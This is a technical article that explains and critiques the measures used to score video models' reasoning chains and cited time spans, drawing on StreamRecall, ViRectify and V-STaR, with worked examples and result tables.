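Precision and recall do not show what went wrong with a particular step. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (Cui, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed check for its StreamRecall benchmark, which has 4,983 questions about 462 videos of cooking, assembly and daily life. Each question is asked at a particular moment, and the evidence for the answer is in the earlier footage. For example, someone about to cut vegetables might ask where the knife is.

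Their Evidence Utilization Cascade has five stages. The first three apply to each reference step.

1. **Locate:** does the model's reasoning mention the event?
2. **Cite:** does it state the event correctly?
3. **Ground:** does it give the event the right role in the argument?
4. **Complete:** how much of the reference chain passes all three tests?
5. **Derive:** does the answer follow from the steps that pass?

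"Ground" has a special meaning here and does not refer to agreement in time.

Adding a fourth step to the passport chain helps show how the scores work. Just before the taxi leaves, the woman opens the drawer for a spoon, with the passport still inside. A model might reason that the boy first put the passport in the drawer, that the woman then packed it in the rucksack, and that it was no longer in the drawer when she fetched the spoon. It then answers "the rucksack" and never mentions the taxi.

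| Reference step | Located (ℓ) | Stated correctly (c) | Right role (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman packs the passport | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boy moves it to the drawer | 1 | 1 | 0 (placed before the packing) |
| Woman opens the drawer | 1 | 0 (says the passport is gone) | – |
| Taxi leaves | 0 | – | – |

With H as the number of reference steps, and Σ meaning the sum over those steps, the scores are as follows.

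| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence recall | Σℓ / H | 3/4 = 75% |
| Citation recall | Σℓc / Σℓ | 2/3 = 67% |
| Role accuracy | Σℓcr / Σℓc | 1/2 = 50% |
| Chain completeness | Σℓcr / H | 1/4 = 25% |
| Answer faithfulness | 1 if the answer follows from the steps with ℓcr = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Only the packing passes all three tests, and "the rucksack" follows from it. So an answer can be faithful in this sense and still be wrong.

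Cui and colleagues also record where each chain first fails. A question passes each of the first three stages only with a perfect score, the fourth with completeness of at least 80%, and the fifth if the answer is faithful. The example fails the first four stages and passes the last, so its first error is at Locate. The error propagation rate is the share of failed stages that directly follow another failed stage, which is three out of four in this example.

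Under these formulas, Complete can never be the first stage to fail, because completeness is the product of the three scores before it and is therefore 100% whenever all three are 100%.

#### What the judge looks at

A language model makes all these judgments from text. Its instructions for "located" are to accept any description with the same meaning, and they add that "timestamps are not required". Evidence recall therefore measures whether the video model mentions the right events, not whether it cites the right times. In the example, the video model could have put the packing at 40 s instead of 20–30 s without losing a point. Only the role test uses time, and only as an event's position in the sequence.

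The instructions also differ from the formulas in three ways. The paper defines "cited" as factually correct, but the judge has to decide whether the model used the observation to reach its answer. A true observation that the model lists but never uses would therefore meet the paper's definition but not the judge's criterion. The judge also gives its own overall estimate of completeness, and it assesses faithfulness from everything the model wrote, including false statements. The judge sees the correct answer and whether the model got it right, which could make it more lenient toward chains with correct answers.

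#### What the models scored

Cui and colleagues tested 11 systems. Six were ordinary video language models that received up to 128 frames from the footage before the question. The other five, including their own EviStream, process the video as it arrives and keep a compressed memory of it. The table shows percentages for six of the 11.

| System | Answer accuracy | Evidence recall | Citation recall | Role accuracy | Chain completeness | Answer faithfulness |
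|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.6 | 62.7 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 51.4 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.5 | 68.3 | 78.1 | 65.3 | 55.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.1 | 71.0 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 97.2 |
| ReKV (streaming) | 37.2 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 57.4 | 44.2 | 83.2 |
| OASIS (streaming) | 38.1 | 69.3 | 79.6 | 69.5 | 56.8 | 91.0 |
| EviStream (streaming) | 43.5 | 72.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 | 88.7 |

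The 11 systems mentioned between 63% and 73% of the necessary events. In all of them, role accuracy was lower than citation recall, so the role test removed a larger share of the remaining steps than the citation test did. Separating the stages helps distinguish systems like ReKV and Qwen3-VL-235B, which mentioned about the same number of events, although ReKV did much worse on the next two tests.

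The last two columns probably reflect the judge's instructions more than the formulas. For Qwen3-VL-235B, multiplying the average scores for the first three stages gives 40%, well below the reported completeness of 59.5%. A simpler explanation for such a large gap is that the judge estimated completeness separately, though an average of products can also exceed the product of averages. Similarly, a faithfulness of 97% is surprising if the answer must follow from verified steps alone, but not if it only has to follow from whatever the model wrote. The accuracy column matches the figures Cui and colleagues report for answers without written reasoning, so it doesn't show how often these chains ended in the right answer.

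### Whether models can find the faulty step

A judge is useful only if it can recognize a faulty step. *ViRectify* (Hei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with over 30,000 flawed reasoning chains about 6,088 video-question pairs. GPT-4o created some of the chains by inserting errors into correct reasoning, and the rest contain natural mistakes made by eight small models. OpenAI's o4-mini then labeled each step as right or wrong and recorded which earlier step caused each error. People checked a subset of these labels.

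In one chain about how many animals appear in a video, the first six steps are correct. Step 7 states that no animal other than a horse is visible, but a dog appears at 0:43–0:47. Step 8 concludes that there is one animal. Both are labeled wrong, although step 8 follows from step 7.

The models being tested had to label every step, cite the moments that show the error, and explain how to correct it.

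| Model | Steps labeled correctly | tIoU of cited evidence | Corrections that reach the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 0.47 | 31.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 76.0% | 0.46 | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.9% | 0.43 | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.8% | 0.28 | 13.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse than chance, since random labels would be right half the time. It may tend to accept steps, which would lower its score because the chains contain 4.8 wrong steps on average. The stronger models did much better, but GPT-5 still mislabeled more than one step in five. Having too few frames may be part of the difficulty, since GPT-5 and the other proprietary models received only 32 per video. Some of the disagreements may also be errors by o4-mini, which produced most of the reference labels.

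Finding the error was easier than fixing it. After Hei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their data, it labeled 82.4% of steps correctly, more than GPT-5, but only 30.5% of its corrections reached the right answer. When they gave the reference labels to a Qwen2.5-VL-7B without this training and asked it to try again, it answered 27.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 11.0% when the labels came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

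The judge should also be at least as capable as the model it assesses, and preferably a different model. GPT-4o corrected 33% of the flawed chains from InternVL3-8B, a much smaller model, while InternVL3-8B corrected 14% of GPT-4o's. Small models were poor at detecting their own mistakes.

### How closely model judges agree with people

Wei and colleagues measured this most directly. Human experts and a Qwen3 model scored the same responses, and the name of the system that wrote each response was hidden from both. Both gave 1 for complete and correct evidence from picture and sound, 0.6 for a right conclusion with incomplete evidence, and 0 for false or misplaced evidence. They gave the same score 90.2% of the time. Agreement ranged from 88.2% on questions about a film's overall themes to 92.4% on questions about a single event. The sample size is 300 responses in the paper's text but 500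 in one row of the results table.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42% of the responses.

These are good results, but they apply to one score for a whole response, whereas judging a chain takes several decisions. If a judge agreed with people on 90.2% of single steps and its errors were independent, it would agree on every step of a four-step chain only 66% of the time.

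Qi and colleagues offer weaker evidence for their judge. They report a correlation of 0.89 across models between overall F1 and final-answer accuracy. Stronger models tend to do better on both, so the correlation could be this high even if the judge made many mistakes on individual steps. Cui and colleagues give no figure for agreement between their judge and people.

None of these comparisons tests whether a judge pairs steps as people would. To measure that, people would have to pair the steps in a sample of responses without seeing the judge's choices.

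## Scoring how well the cited time matches

After pairing a model's steps with the reference steps, an evaluator has to decide how much credit each cited time deserves. Suppose a 100-second video shows a man watering a potted plant at 10–20 s and a cat knocking it off the windowsill at 45–50 s. The question is why there is wet soil on the carpet. A model answers correctly and gives both steps, citing 12–22 s for the watering and 40–60 s for the cat. The first interval is two seconds late, and the second covers the whole event plus 15 seconds of other footage.

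### Measures for a single step

The usual measures start from the overlap between the cited span and the reference span. This overlap is 8 seconds for the watering and 5 seconds for the cat. The measures differ in what they divide it by.

| Measure | Formula | Watering | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| tIoU | overlap / (cited length + reference length − overlap) | 8/12 = 0.67 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Hit at 0.5 | 1 if tIoU is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
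| IoP | overlap / cited length | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Coverage | overlap / reference length | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/5 = 1 |

IoP (intersection over prediction) is the share of the cited span that lies inside the reference span. Coverage, also called IoG (intersection over ground truth), is the share of the reference span that the citation includes. *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) uses both alongside tIoU. tIoU can be calculated from these two measures, but they also show what kind of mistake a model made, which tIoU alone can't. The cat step has high coverage and low IoP, so its citation is too wide. The watering step has equal coverage and IoP, so its citation is the right length but shifted.

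1 / tIoU = 1 / IoP + 1 / coverage − 1

Which mistake matters more depends on the use. *Zoom-Zero* (2025) describes a model that zooms in on the segment it locates, and the paper reports coverage to check that the segment contains the key frames. *What You Ask is What You Ground* explains that NExT-GQA's main score instead requires a correct answer and an IoP of at least 0.5. That rules out the wide citation for the cat, but a model that cited only half a second of the watering would have a perfect IoP and a tIoU of 0.05.

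Hit rates depend heavily on the threshold. For a ten-second event, a citation of the right length can be off by up to 5.4 seconds at a threshold of 0.3, 3.3 seconds at 0.5 and 1.8 seconds at 0.7. *TimeScope* (2025) therefore reports hit rates at all three thresholds, along with the mean tIoU, which equals the average hit rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. On the V-STaR benchmark, the model in *SER* (2026) reached hit rates of 41.3% at 0.3, 25.1% at 0.5 and 12.8% at 0.7, with a mean tIoU of 0.28.

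### The soft score of Video-HolmesV2

With a threshold of 0.5, a tIoU of 0.49 gets no credit and one of 0.51 gets full credit. Wei and colleagues replaced the threshold with a score that falls gradually. It multiplies a length ratio by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) penalty on the distance between the centers of the two spans.

Soft score = (shorter length / longer length) × exp(−max(0, d − a)² / (2 × (0.5 × L)²))

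Here d is the distance between the centers, L is the length of the reference span, and a is an allowance for small timing drift. When a = 0, the two steps score as follows.

Watering: (10 / 10) × exp(−2² / (2 × 5²)) = 1 × 0.92 = 0.92

Cat: (5 / 20) × exp(−2.5² / (2 × 2.5²)) = 0.25 × 0.61 = 0.15

The soft score penalizes a shifted citation much less than tIoU does. A citation of the right length that barely reaches a tIoU of 0.5 gets a soft score of 0.80. But the soft score penalizes a citation that is too long at least as much as tIoU does. If one span contains the other, the length ratio equals the tIoU, and any distance between the centers lowers the soft score further.

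The formula also gives some credit when the spans don't overlap. A citation of 20–30 s for the watering scores 0.14, even though it starts just as the man stops. This conflicts with the rule that the judge compares meaning only where the times overlap. Wei and colleagues write that condition as a temporal score above 0, but the Gaussian is always above 0, so the software needs a separate test for overlap.

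The drift allowance is even less clear. Wei and colleagues set it to 5% of "avg duration" but don't say what the duration refers to. If they mean evidence spans of about ten seconds, the allowance is half a second. If they mean their videos, which average 43 minutes, it is over two minutes. A ten-second citation could then miss a ten-second event by two minutes and still get a perfect score.

### Why each step needs its own score

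Suppose the model had swapped its times, citing exactly 45–50 s for the watering and exactly 10–20 s for the cat. Each step would then have a tIoU of 0, because its cited span shows the other event. But some evaluators merge all the cited spans into one set and all the reference spans into another before comparing them. This pooled tIoU would be 1, because the two sets cover the same 15 seconds of video.

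Scoring each step by its best overlap with any reference span has the same weakness. *TimeThink* scores steps this way during training, where its evidence segments belong to the whole question rather than to particular steps. The swapped chain would get full marks, and so would a chain that cited 10–20 s for both steps.

Another shortcut is to draw one interval from the earliest cited start to the latest cited end. Wu and colleagues do this to adapt NExT-GQA's test to answers with several citations, and they require at least half of the interval to lie inside a single reference span. A model that cited both events in the example perfectly would fail, because the interval would run from 10 to 50 s and only 10 of its 40 seconds would lie inside the longer reference span.

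These choices can reverse a ranking. Wu and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro with their own system on VRBench, using the same stored outputs for each measure.

| Measure on VRBench | Gemini-2.5-Pro | ASSEMBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled tIoU | 17.7% | 11.8% |
| One-to-one matching (F1) | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Correct answer and one enclosing interval with IoP of at least 0.5 | 9.7% | 16.8% |

For the one-to-one F1, precision is the total tIoU of the matched pairs divided by the number of cited spans, and recall is the same total divided by the number of reference spans.

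Pooling can also favor systems that cite more video. ASSEMBLE selects evidence when it plans an answer and gives its final citations at the end. On VRBench, the average amount of cited video rose from 96 to 160 seconds between these two stages. Pooled tIoU rose from 9.5% to 11.6%, while one-to-one F1 rose only from 6.9% to 7.2%.

However, one-to-one matching is too harsh when several citations describe parts of one long event. Suppose a reference span lasts 90 seconds and a model cites three consecutive 30-second segments that cover it exactly. The pooled tIoU is 1, but only one segment can be matched to the reference span, so the F1 is 0.17. This matters on VRBench, where the reference spans are often long and ASSEMBLE's catalog entries last about 30 seconds. It is probably fairest to pool the times cited within each step, but never across steps.

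One-to-one matching by time doesn't detect swapped steps either. *EG-VQA* (2026) avoids this problem with a score, EG-F1, that counts only pairs that pass both a threshold for time and a threshold for meaning. The swapped chain scores 0 if the software that compares descriptions can distinguish watering a plant from knocking it over.

### Combining the steps

An evaluator can combine the step scores by taking their mean, calculating the share of steps that are hits, or requiring every step to be a hit. The table compares these three methods with pooled scoring for the original citations, the swapped citations, and a model that cites the entire 100 seconds for both steps.

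| Score for the chain | Original citations | Swapped citations | Whole video for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tIoU | 0.41 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Mean tIoU | 0.46 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Mean coverage | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of hits at 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Every step a hit at 0.5 | No | No | No |

The mean preserves the most detail, but it can hide a failed step. A chain with one perfect time and one complete miss has the same mean as a chain with two moderately accurate times. The share of hits shows what fraction of the steps a reader could rely on. Requiring every step to be a hit is appropriate if the argument depends on every step, but it makes long chains much harder to pass.

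Evaluators also have to decide what to divide the total score by. *CaST-Bench* adds up the tIoU of the matched evidence and divides by the number of items in the reference, so omissions lower the score but extra citations don't. Wei and colleagues divide their temporal score by the number of cited spans, so extra citations lower the score but omissions don't. If the model had mentioned only the watering, it would score 0.33 under the *CaST-Bench* rule and 0.92 under Wei and colleagues'. If it had added two invented steps to the original chain, its *CaST-Bench* score would stay at 0.46, but its score under Wei and colleagues' rule would fall from 0.54 to 0.27.

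Averaging over many chains involves a similar choice, between weighting each step equally and weighting each chain equally. If a model gets both steps of a two-step chain right but only two steps of an eight-step chain, its share of hits is 40% when weighted by step and 63% when weighted by chain.

#### Giving credit only when the answer is right

Grounded accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with a citation that counts as a hit. For a chain, the evaluator has to define a hit for the whole set of steps. *CaST-Bench* counts a chain as a hit if its average match reaches a threshold, and its faithful answer rate is the share of questions with both a correct answer and a hit. Its spurious answer rate is the share with a correct answer but no cited item that reaches the threshold. A correct answer falls into neither group if at least one item reaches the threshold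 but the average does not. This would happen with the plant chain if the same rules used time alone and a threshold of 0.5, because its mean is 0.46 but the watering scores 0.67. *CaST-Bench* also compares boxes drawn around objects, so its rates measure location as well as time.

Wei and colleagues give partial credit. They average the temporal score with the score for meaning.

Meaning score = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

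Evidence score = (temporal score + meaning score) / 2

Total = 0.6 × A + 0.4 × A × evidence score

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the plant example, the temporal score is 0.54. If both descriptions are correct, the meaning score is 1, the evidence score is 0.77 and the total is 0.91. The swapped chain would have a temporal score of 1 and a meaning score of 0, and its total would still be 0.80.

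This total depends much more on the answer than on the evidence. A model that answered every question correctly but cited only irrelevant moments would score 0.6, despite a grounded accuracy of zero. A model that answered half of the questions correctly with perfect evidence would score lower, at 0.5, even though its grounded accuracy would be 50%.

The totals Wei and colleagues report also match this formula when it uses each model's average accuracy and average evidence score. Averaging per-question totals would give the same result only if the evidence average covers just the correctly answered questions, or if evidence quality is unrelated to correctness.

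### How scores mislead

#### Wide spans

A model can get perfect coverage by citing the whole video. It can also pass any test that accepts the slightest overlap. According to *TimeThink*, the long-video benchmark CG-Bench uses such a test, requiring a tIoU above 0. In an hour-long video, a ten-minute citation around a ten-second event would pass, although its tIoU is 0.02 and a reader would have to search all ten minutes for the event.

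Wu and colleagues' test requires that the answer be correct and that at least half of the citations overlap a reference span. To check how easily citations could pass by chance, they kept each answer but replaced its citations with random ones from the same video, matching the originals in number and length.

| Benchmark | Grounded accuracy, real citations | Grounded accuracy, random citations |
|---|---|---|
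| Video-Holmes | 16.8% | 15.7% |
| VRBench | 34.9% | 20.9% |
| CG-Bench | 27.3% | 4.8% |

On Video-Holmes, ASSEMBLE's citations cover about half of each video on average, so random citations score almost as well. The comparison slightly understates the difference, because 52% of the random sets were identical to the originals. The sets that differed lowered the score by about 2.3 percentage points on average. This gap is still small, which suggests that grounded accuracy on this benchmark mostly reflects whether the answers are correct.

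A tIoU threshold gives better protection, but not if the reference spans are also wide. *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2021) examined ActivityNet Captions, a dataset that pairs sentences with moments in videos, and found that 40% of the sentences refer to a moment longer than 30% of the video, 20% to one longer than half, and 10% to one longer than 70%. A rule that always cites the whole video would therefore have hit rates of about 40%, 20% and 10% at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. These are close to the rates that *SER* reports for V-STaR. Because the datasets differ, the hit rates alone don't show whether its model is better than the rule.

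*A Survey on Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to reduce the credit for each hit according to how far its start and end are from the reference, relative to the length of the video. If an event lasts from 30 to 70 s in a 100-second video, citing the whole video is a hit at the 0.3 threshold. Both boundaries are off by 30% of the video, so the credit falls from 1 to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

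#### Many short spans

Some evaluators accept several guesses and count a hit if any is close enough. A model could then divide the plant video into ten-second pieces and cite all ten for every step. One of them would match the watering exactly. Even if a ten-second event were split evenly between two pieces, each piece would have a tIoU of 0.33, which is a hit at a threshold of 0.3. Dividing the number of hits by the number of citations prevents this. Under the one-to-one F1, citing ten pieces for one event scores at most 0.18.

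#### Short events and long videos

Like tIoU, the soft score is lower for the same timing error when the event is shorter, because its penalty depends on the length of the reference span. A citation of the right length that is one second late gets a soft score of 0.98 for a ten-second event, but 0.14 for a one-second event. Neither measure can fairly compare two models tested on different mixtures of short and long events.

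Scores also tend to be lower on long videos. *Zoom-Zero* attributes this to a larger denominator in tIoU. However, the denominator contains only the cited and reference spans, so it grows only if those spans do. A low score on a long video may mean that the model cited too much or cited the wrong place entirely. Coverage helps to distinguish the two.

#### Single timestamps

Some evaluators score single timestamps with a tolerance in seconds. *Know-Show* (2025) accepts times within 2, 4 or 6 seconds of the reference. The tolerance is the same for short and long events, but the chance of a lucky guess depends on the length of the video. In a 30-second video, a model that always answers "15 seconds" is within 6 seconds of 40% of all possible times. In an hour-long video, any single guess is within 6 seconds of only 0.3% of them.

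### What to report with a score

A published grounding score is hard to interpret unless the evaluators also state:

- the formula and thresholds, with the mean tIoU next to any hit rate
- how they paired the steps, and whether they pooled times within or across steps
- what they did with missing times, unreadable times and single timestamps
- how they combined the steps, and whether a wrong answer sets the score to zero
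- the typical lengths of the cited spans, the reference spans and the videos
- how many frames each model received

Separate scores are more useful than a single total. Jiao and colleagues score answer accuracy, reasoning quality and grounding separately, but their grounding score combines times with object positions, so a low value doesn't show which was wrong. They gave every model the same prompt and two frames per second.

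The report should also give the number of questions and a margin of error. Questions about the same video are not independent, so Wu and colleagues calculate the margin for several of their comparisons by resampling whole videos. On their 485 VRBench questions, the difference in grounded accuracy between two ways of prompting the same model has a margin of about ±3 percentage points. A human score on the same questions gives a realistic upper reference point. For example, Feng and colleagues found a mean tIoU of 0.74 between two people.

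Finally, the report should include the scores of a rule that always cites the whole video, which you can calculate without running a model. For each step, the rule's tIoU and IoP both equal the length of the reference span divided by the length of the video, and its coverage is always 1.

The baseline score from citing the whole video can be surprisingly high when videos are short. According to *What You Ask is What You Ground*, the reference segment takes up about 40% of the video in the STAR benchmark, roughly twice the share in NExT-GQA, so this baseline would have a mean tIoU of about 0.4 on STAR and 0.2 on NExT-GQA. *TimeThink* compares several systems on NExT-GQA. Three older ones have a mean tIoU of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19, no better than the baseline, while *TimeThink*'s own model scores 0.36.

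The baseline may be even harder to beat in *CaST-Bench*, where a piece of evidence lasts 5.65 seconds on average and a video lasts 13.68 seconds. Dividing the two gives the whole-video rule a score of about 0.41, while the best model tested scored 0.28. This comparison is only approximate because a ratio of averages can differ from an average of ratios. The benchmark also matches evidence using object boxes, so the rule would need correct boxes to receive any credit for time.

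## Asking what, when and where in sequence

Pairing steps is hard because every model divides its reasoning differently. *V-STaR*, by Cheng and colleagues, avoids this problem by asking all models the same short questions about one event: what happened, when, and where in the picture. The first version appeared in March 2025 with results for 14 models, and the 2026 version, published in the Findings track of the computer vision conference CVPR, has results for 16.

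### The videos and the questions

The benchmark has 2,094 videos, which run from 15 seconds to 59 minutes and average 110 seconds. They come from three datasets that already had human labels: VidSTG (which marks both times and objects), TVQA+, and GOT-10k (a collection of clips for object tracking).

Most of these videos last less than three minutes. To get longer ones, Cheng and colleagues took YouTube videos of up to an hour and inserted GOT-10k clips at random points, so the reference span is the position of the insert. In one example, a clip of a black rhinoceros walking behind some trees is inserted into an animated film at 44–51.9 s. Labels made this way are exact, but a model could find the rhinoceros by noticing a cut to unrelated footage. *Supplementary Materials for V-STaR* lists the lack of labels for real long videos as a limitation.

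Software removed videos shorter than 15 seconds and events that fill more than half of their video. The remaining events last 9 seconds on average. GPT-4-Turbo then used each question, its answer and its labels to write the "when" and "where" questions and a worked chain of reasoning, which is not used for scoring. Two expert annotators checked and corrected the results.

Each event has two sequences of questions. The table shows them for a scene from a television series, where the first question is "What does Leonard look at when he talks to his friends?"

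| Sequence | Question | True information in the prompt | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | What does he look at? | None | His laptop |
| What-when-where | When does he look at his laptop? | The answer | 0–7.83 s |
| What-when-where | Where is the laptop? | The answer and the time | A box for each second |
| What-where-when | Where is the laptop? | The answer and the number of boxes | Boxes, each with its second |
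| What-where-when | When does he look at his laptop? | The answer and the boxes, without their times | 0–7.83 s |

Error-isolated evaluation gives a model the correct answers to earlier steps before testing it on the next one. If the model wrongly says that Leonard looks at his phone, the next question still asks about the laptop, which is the correct answer. Otherwise the model would search for a phone, and its "when" and "where" replies could both fail because of the first mistake. Cheng and colleagues report that supplying correct intermediate answers raised spatial overlap from 2.15% to 13.59%. The second figure is Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score in the first sequence. But the model never has to build on its own earlier replies, so the results don't measure how often it would get every step right without this help.

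A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, scores the "what" answers from 0 to 3. Cheng and colleagues write that scores above 2 count as correct, but a score of exactly 2 ("largely correct") must count too. If only 3s counted, GPT-4o's accuracy of 60.78% would require an average score of at least 1.82, but its reported average is 1.71.

The "when" score is the mean tIoU, written here as a percentage. The "where" score applies the same idea to boxes, dividing the area two boxes share by the area they cover together.

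### The combined score

GPT-4o scored 60.78% for "what", 16.67% for "when" and 6.47% for "where" in the first sequence. The simplest summary is the arithmetic mean, 27.97%. Cheng and colleagues wanted a summary less sensitive to one extreme value, so they considered the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores' product, which would be 18.7% for GPT-4o. However, this mean is zero whenever any score is zero, and some models produced no usable boxes.

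They therefore use a formula they call the logarithmic geometric mean, or LGM. With A for accuracy, T for mean tIoU and S for mean spatial overlap, all as fractions, it is:

LGM = −(100 / 3) × [ln(1 − A + ε) + ln(1 − T + ε) + ln(1 − S + ε)]

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents the logarithm of zero. GPT-4o's score works out as follows.

LGM = −(100 / 3) × [ln 0.3922 + ln 0.8333 + ln 0.9353]

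= (100 / 3) × (0.9360 + 0.1824 + 0.0669) = 39.51

Accuracy supplies 79% of this total, time 15% and place 6%.

Despite its name, the LGM is based on the logarithm of the geometric mean of the shortfalls (the distances from a perfect score), not of the scores themselves. As a result, one very high score raises the LGM sharply, whereas an ordinary geometric mean is pulled down sharply by one very low score. At GPT-4o's level, another percentage point of accuracy adds 0.86 to the LGM, and another point of tIoU adds only 0.40. A model that scored 27.97% on all three questions would have the same arithmetic mean as GPT-4o but an LGM of just 32.8.

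A model can therefore get a high LGM with hardly any grounding. A model with 70% accuracy and zero for both time and place would have an LGM of 40.1, higher than any of the 16 models reached in the first sequence. Video-CCAM-v1.2 is close to this case. It answered 59.35% of the "what" questions correctly, but had a mean tIoU of 1.5% and no usable boxes. It ranked fifth with an LGM of 30.5, ahead of Video-LLaMA3, which had an LGM of 27.1 and a mean tIoU of 23.0%. On videos in the "shows" category, Video-CCAM had the highest LGM, 56.4, with a mean tIoU of 5.5%, while Gemini-2-Flash had an LGM of 38.3 with a mean tIoU of 29.8%.

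The plain geometric mean would put Qwen2.5-VL-7B first overall with 20.4%, and GPT-4o third. Neither ranking is right for every purpose, but the tIoU column, rather than the total, is the relevant measure for cited times.

### What the 16 models scored

The table lists the models by accuracy, with all scores except the LGM in percent. "First" is what-when-where and "second" is what-where-when.

| Model | What | When, first | When, second | Where, first | Where, second | LGM, first |
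|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 16.7 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 39.5 |
| Video-CCAM-v1.2 | 59.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | – | – | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.3 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 11.5 | 7.6 | 13.6 | 2.0 | 35.2 |
| Gemini-2-Flash | 53.0 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 36.1 |
| LLaVA-Video | 49.5 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 27.1 |
| InternVL-2.5-38B | 48.1 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
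| InternVL-2.5-8B | 44.2 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 22.7 |
| Video-LLaMA3 | 41.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 27.1 |
| VTimeLLM | 41.5 | 17.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| VideoChat2 | 36.2 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 20.7 |
| TimeChat | 26.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | – | – | 14.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 25.9 | 19.2 | 17.5 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 20.4 |
| Oryx-1.5 | 20.5 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 16.1 |
| TRACE | 17.6 | 19.7 | 17.1 | – | – | 13.8 |
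| Sa2VA | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 37.5 | 19.0 |

A model's ability to answer questions is barely related to its ability to locate moments or objects. TRACE, a model built to find moments, ranked next to last in answer accuracy but third at finding the right time. Sa2VA, which specializes in outlining objects, was by far the best at "where" but almost never found the right time.

#### A rule that always cites the whole video

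The reference moments fill 19.3% of their videos on average, so always answering with the whole video would give a mean tIoU of 19.3%. Of the 16 models, only Gemini-2-Flash, Video-LLaMA3 and TRACE score higher than that in the first sequence, and TRACE falls below it in the second.

The rule looks much worse on hit rates. No event fills more than half of its video, so the rule would have almost no hits at a threshold of 0.5, where GPT-4o had a hit rate of 10.4% and Gemini-2-Flash 15.8%. The models' low averages therefore combine some good spans with many that miss completely or almost completely. Some of the misses are refusals, as in the rhinoceros example, where models replied that they couldn't help or that the video showed no such moment.

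#### Short and long videos

Differences in input explain part of the spread. Cheng and colleagues sampled one frame per second up to each model's limit, which was 128 frames for GPT-4o, 64 for LLaVA-Video and the smaller InternVL model, and 16 for VideoChat2. They set no limit for Gemini-2-Flash.

GPT-4o's mean tIoU in the first sequence was 19.2% on videos of up to a minute and 1.4% on videos longer than three minutes. In a 25-minute video, 128 frames are about 12 seconds apart, so a nine-second event can fall between two of them. Gemini-2-Flash scored 22.7% on the short videos and 47.0% on the long ones. Cheng and colleagues infer from its steadier performance that it encodes time hierarchically. The frame limits are a simpler explanation for the gap between the two models, and the inserted clips probably explain why Gemini did better on long videos than on short ones. The published percentages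 imply there were only about 93 long videos.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 56.4% on short videos to 6.5% on long ones. Qwen2-VL, an older model with the same frame limit, scored 38.7% on the long ones. A technical failure with long inputs seems a more likely cause of such a large drop than poor reasoning.

### What changes with the order

Cheng and colleagues included the second sequence to test whether the order of reasoning matters. Every model that produced boxes, except Sa2VA, did worse on "where" when it was asked before "when". Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell furthest, from 13.6% to 2.0%. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of time and space but can't carry evidence from one step to the next.

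However, the two "where" questions are different tasks. In the first sequence, the prompt gives the time span and the model only has to draw the boxes. In the second, the model must also decide which seconds the boxes belong to, and a perfect box at the wrong second scores zero. A rough estimate of a model's score on the second task is its score with the time supplied multiplied by its score for finding the time. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B that is 13.59% × 11.48%, or 1.6%, close to its reported 2.0%. For most other models the estimate is also below the reported score. Having to find the time is therefore enough to account for the drop.

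The "when" results are more puzzling. When the second sequence added the true boxes to the prompt without their times, mean tIoU fell for 10 of the 16 models and rose for only six. The boxes ought to help, because they show where in the picture to look and their number roughly indicates how long the event lasts, since the labels have one box per second or one every two seconds. VTimeLLM dropped from 17.1% to 6.0%. In the first version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues attributed this to too much spatial information in the prompt, which is plausible for a model without much training on coordinates.

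These results show that models are sensitive to what a prompt contains. They are weaker evidence about the order in which a model reasons, because the model is given the correct earlier answers with each question and never has to continue from its own.

### Right answers with the right moment

Averages can't show whether a model answers and locates the same questions correctly, so Cheng and colleagues report how often it does both. Their label for this rate, "Acc|tIoU@0.3", looks like a conditional probability, such as the accuracy among questions the model locates correctly. The supplement doesn't define it, but the first version of the paper describes it as a percentage of samples. That makes it grounded accuracy at a threshold of 0.3, the share of *all* questions that the model both answers and locates correctly.

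The numbers also favor that reading, because the other two are unlikely. If GPT-4o's 15.12% were its accuracy on the questions it located, that accuracy would be far below its overall accuracy of 60.78%. If 15.12% were the hit rate among correct answers, correct answers would have a lower hit rate than questions overall (23.14%).

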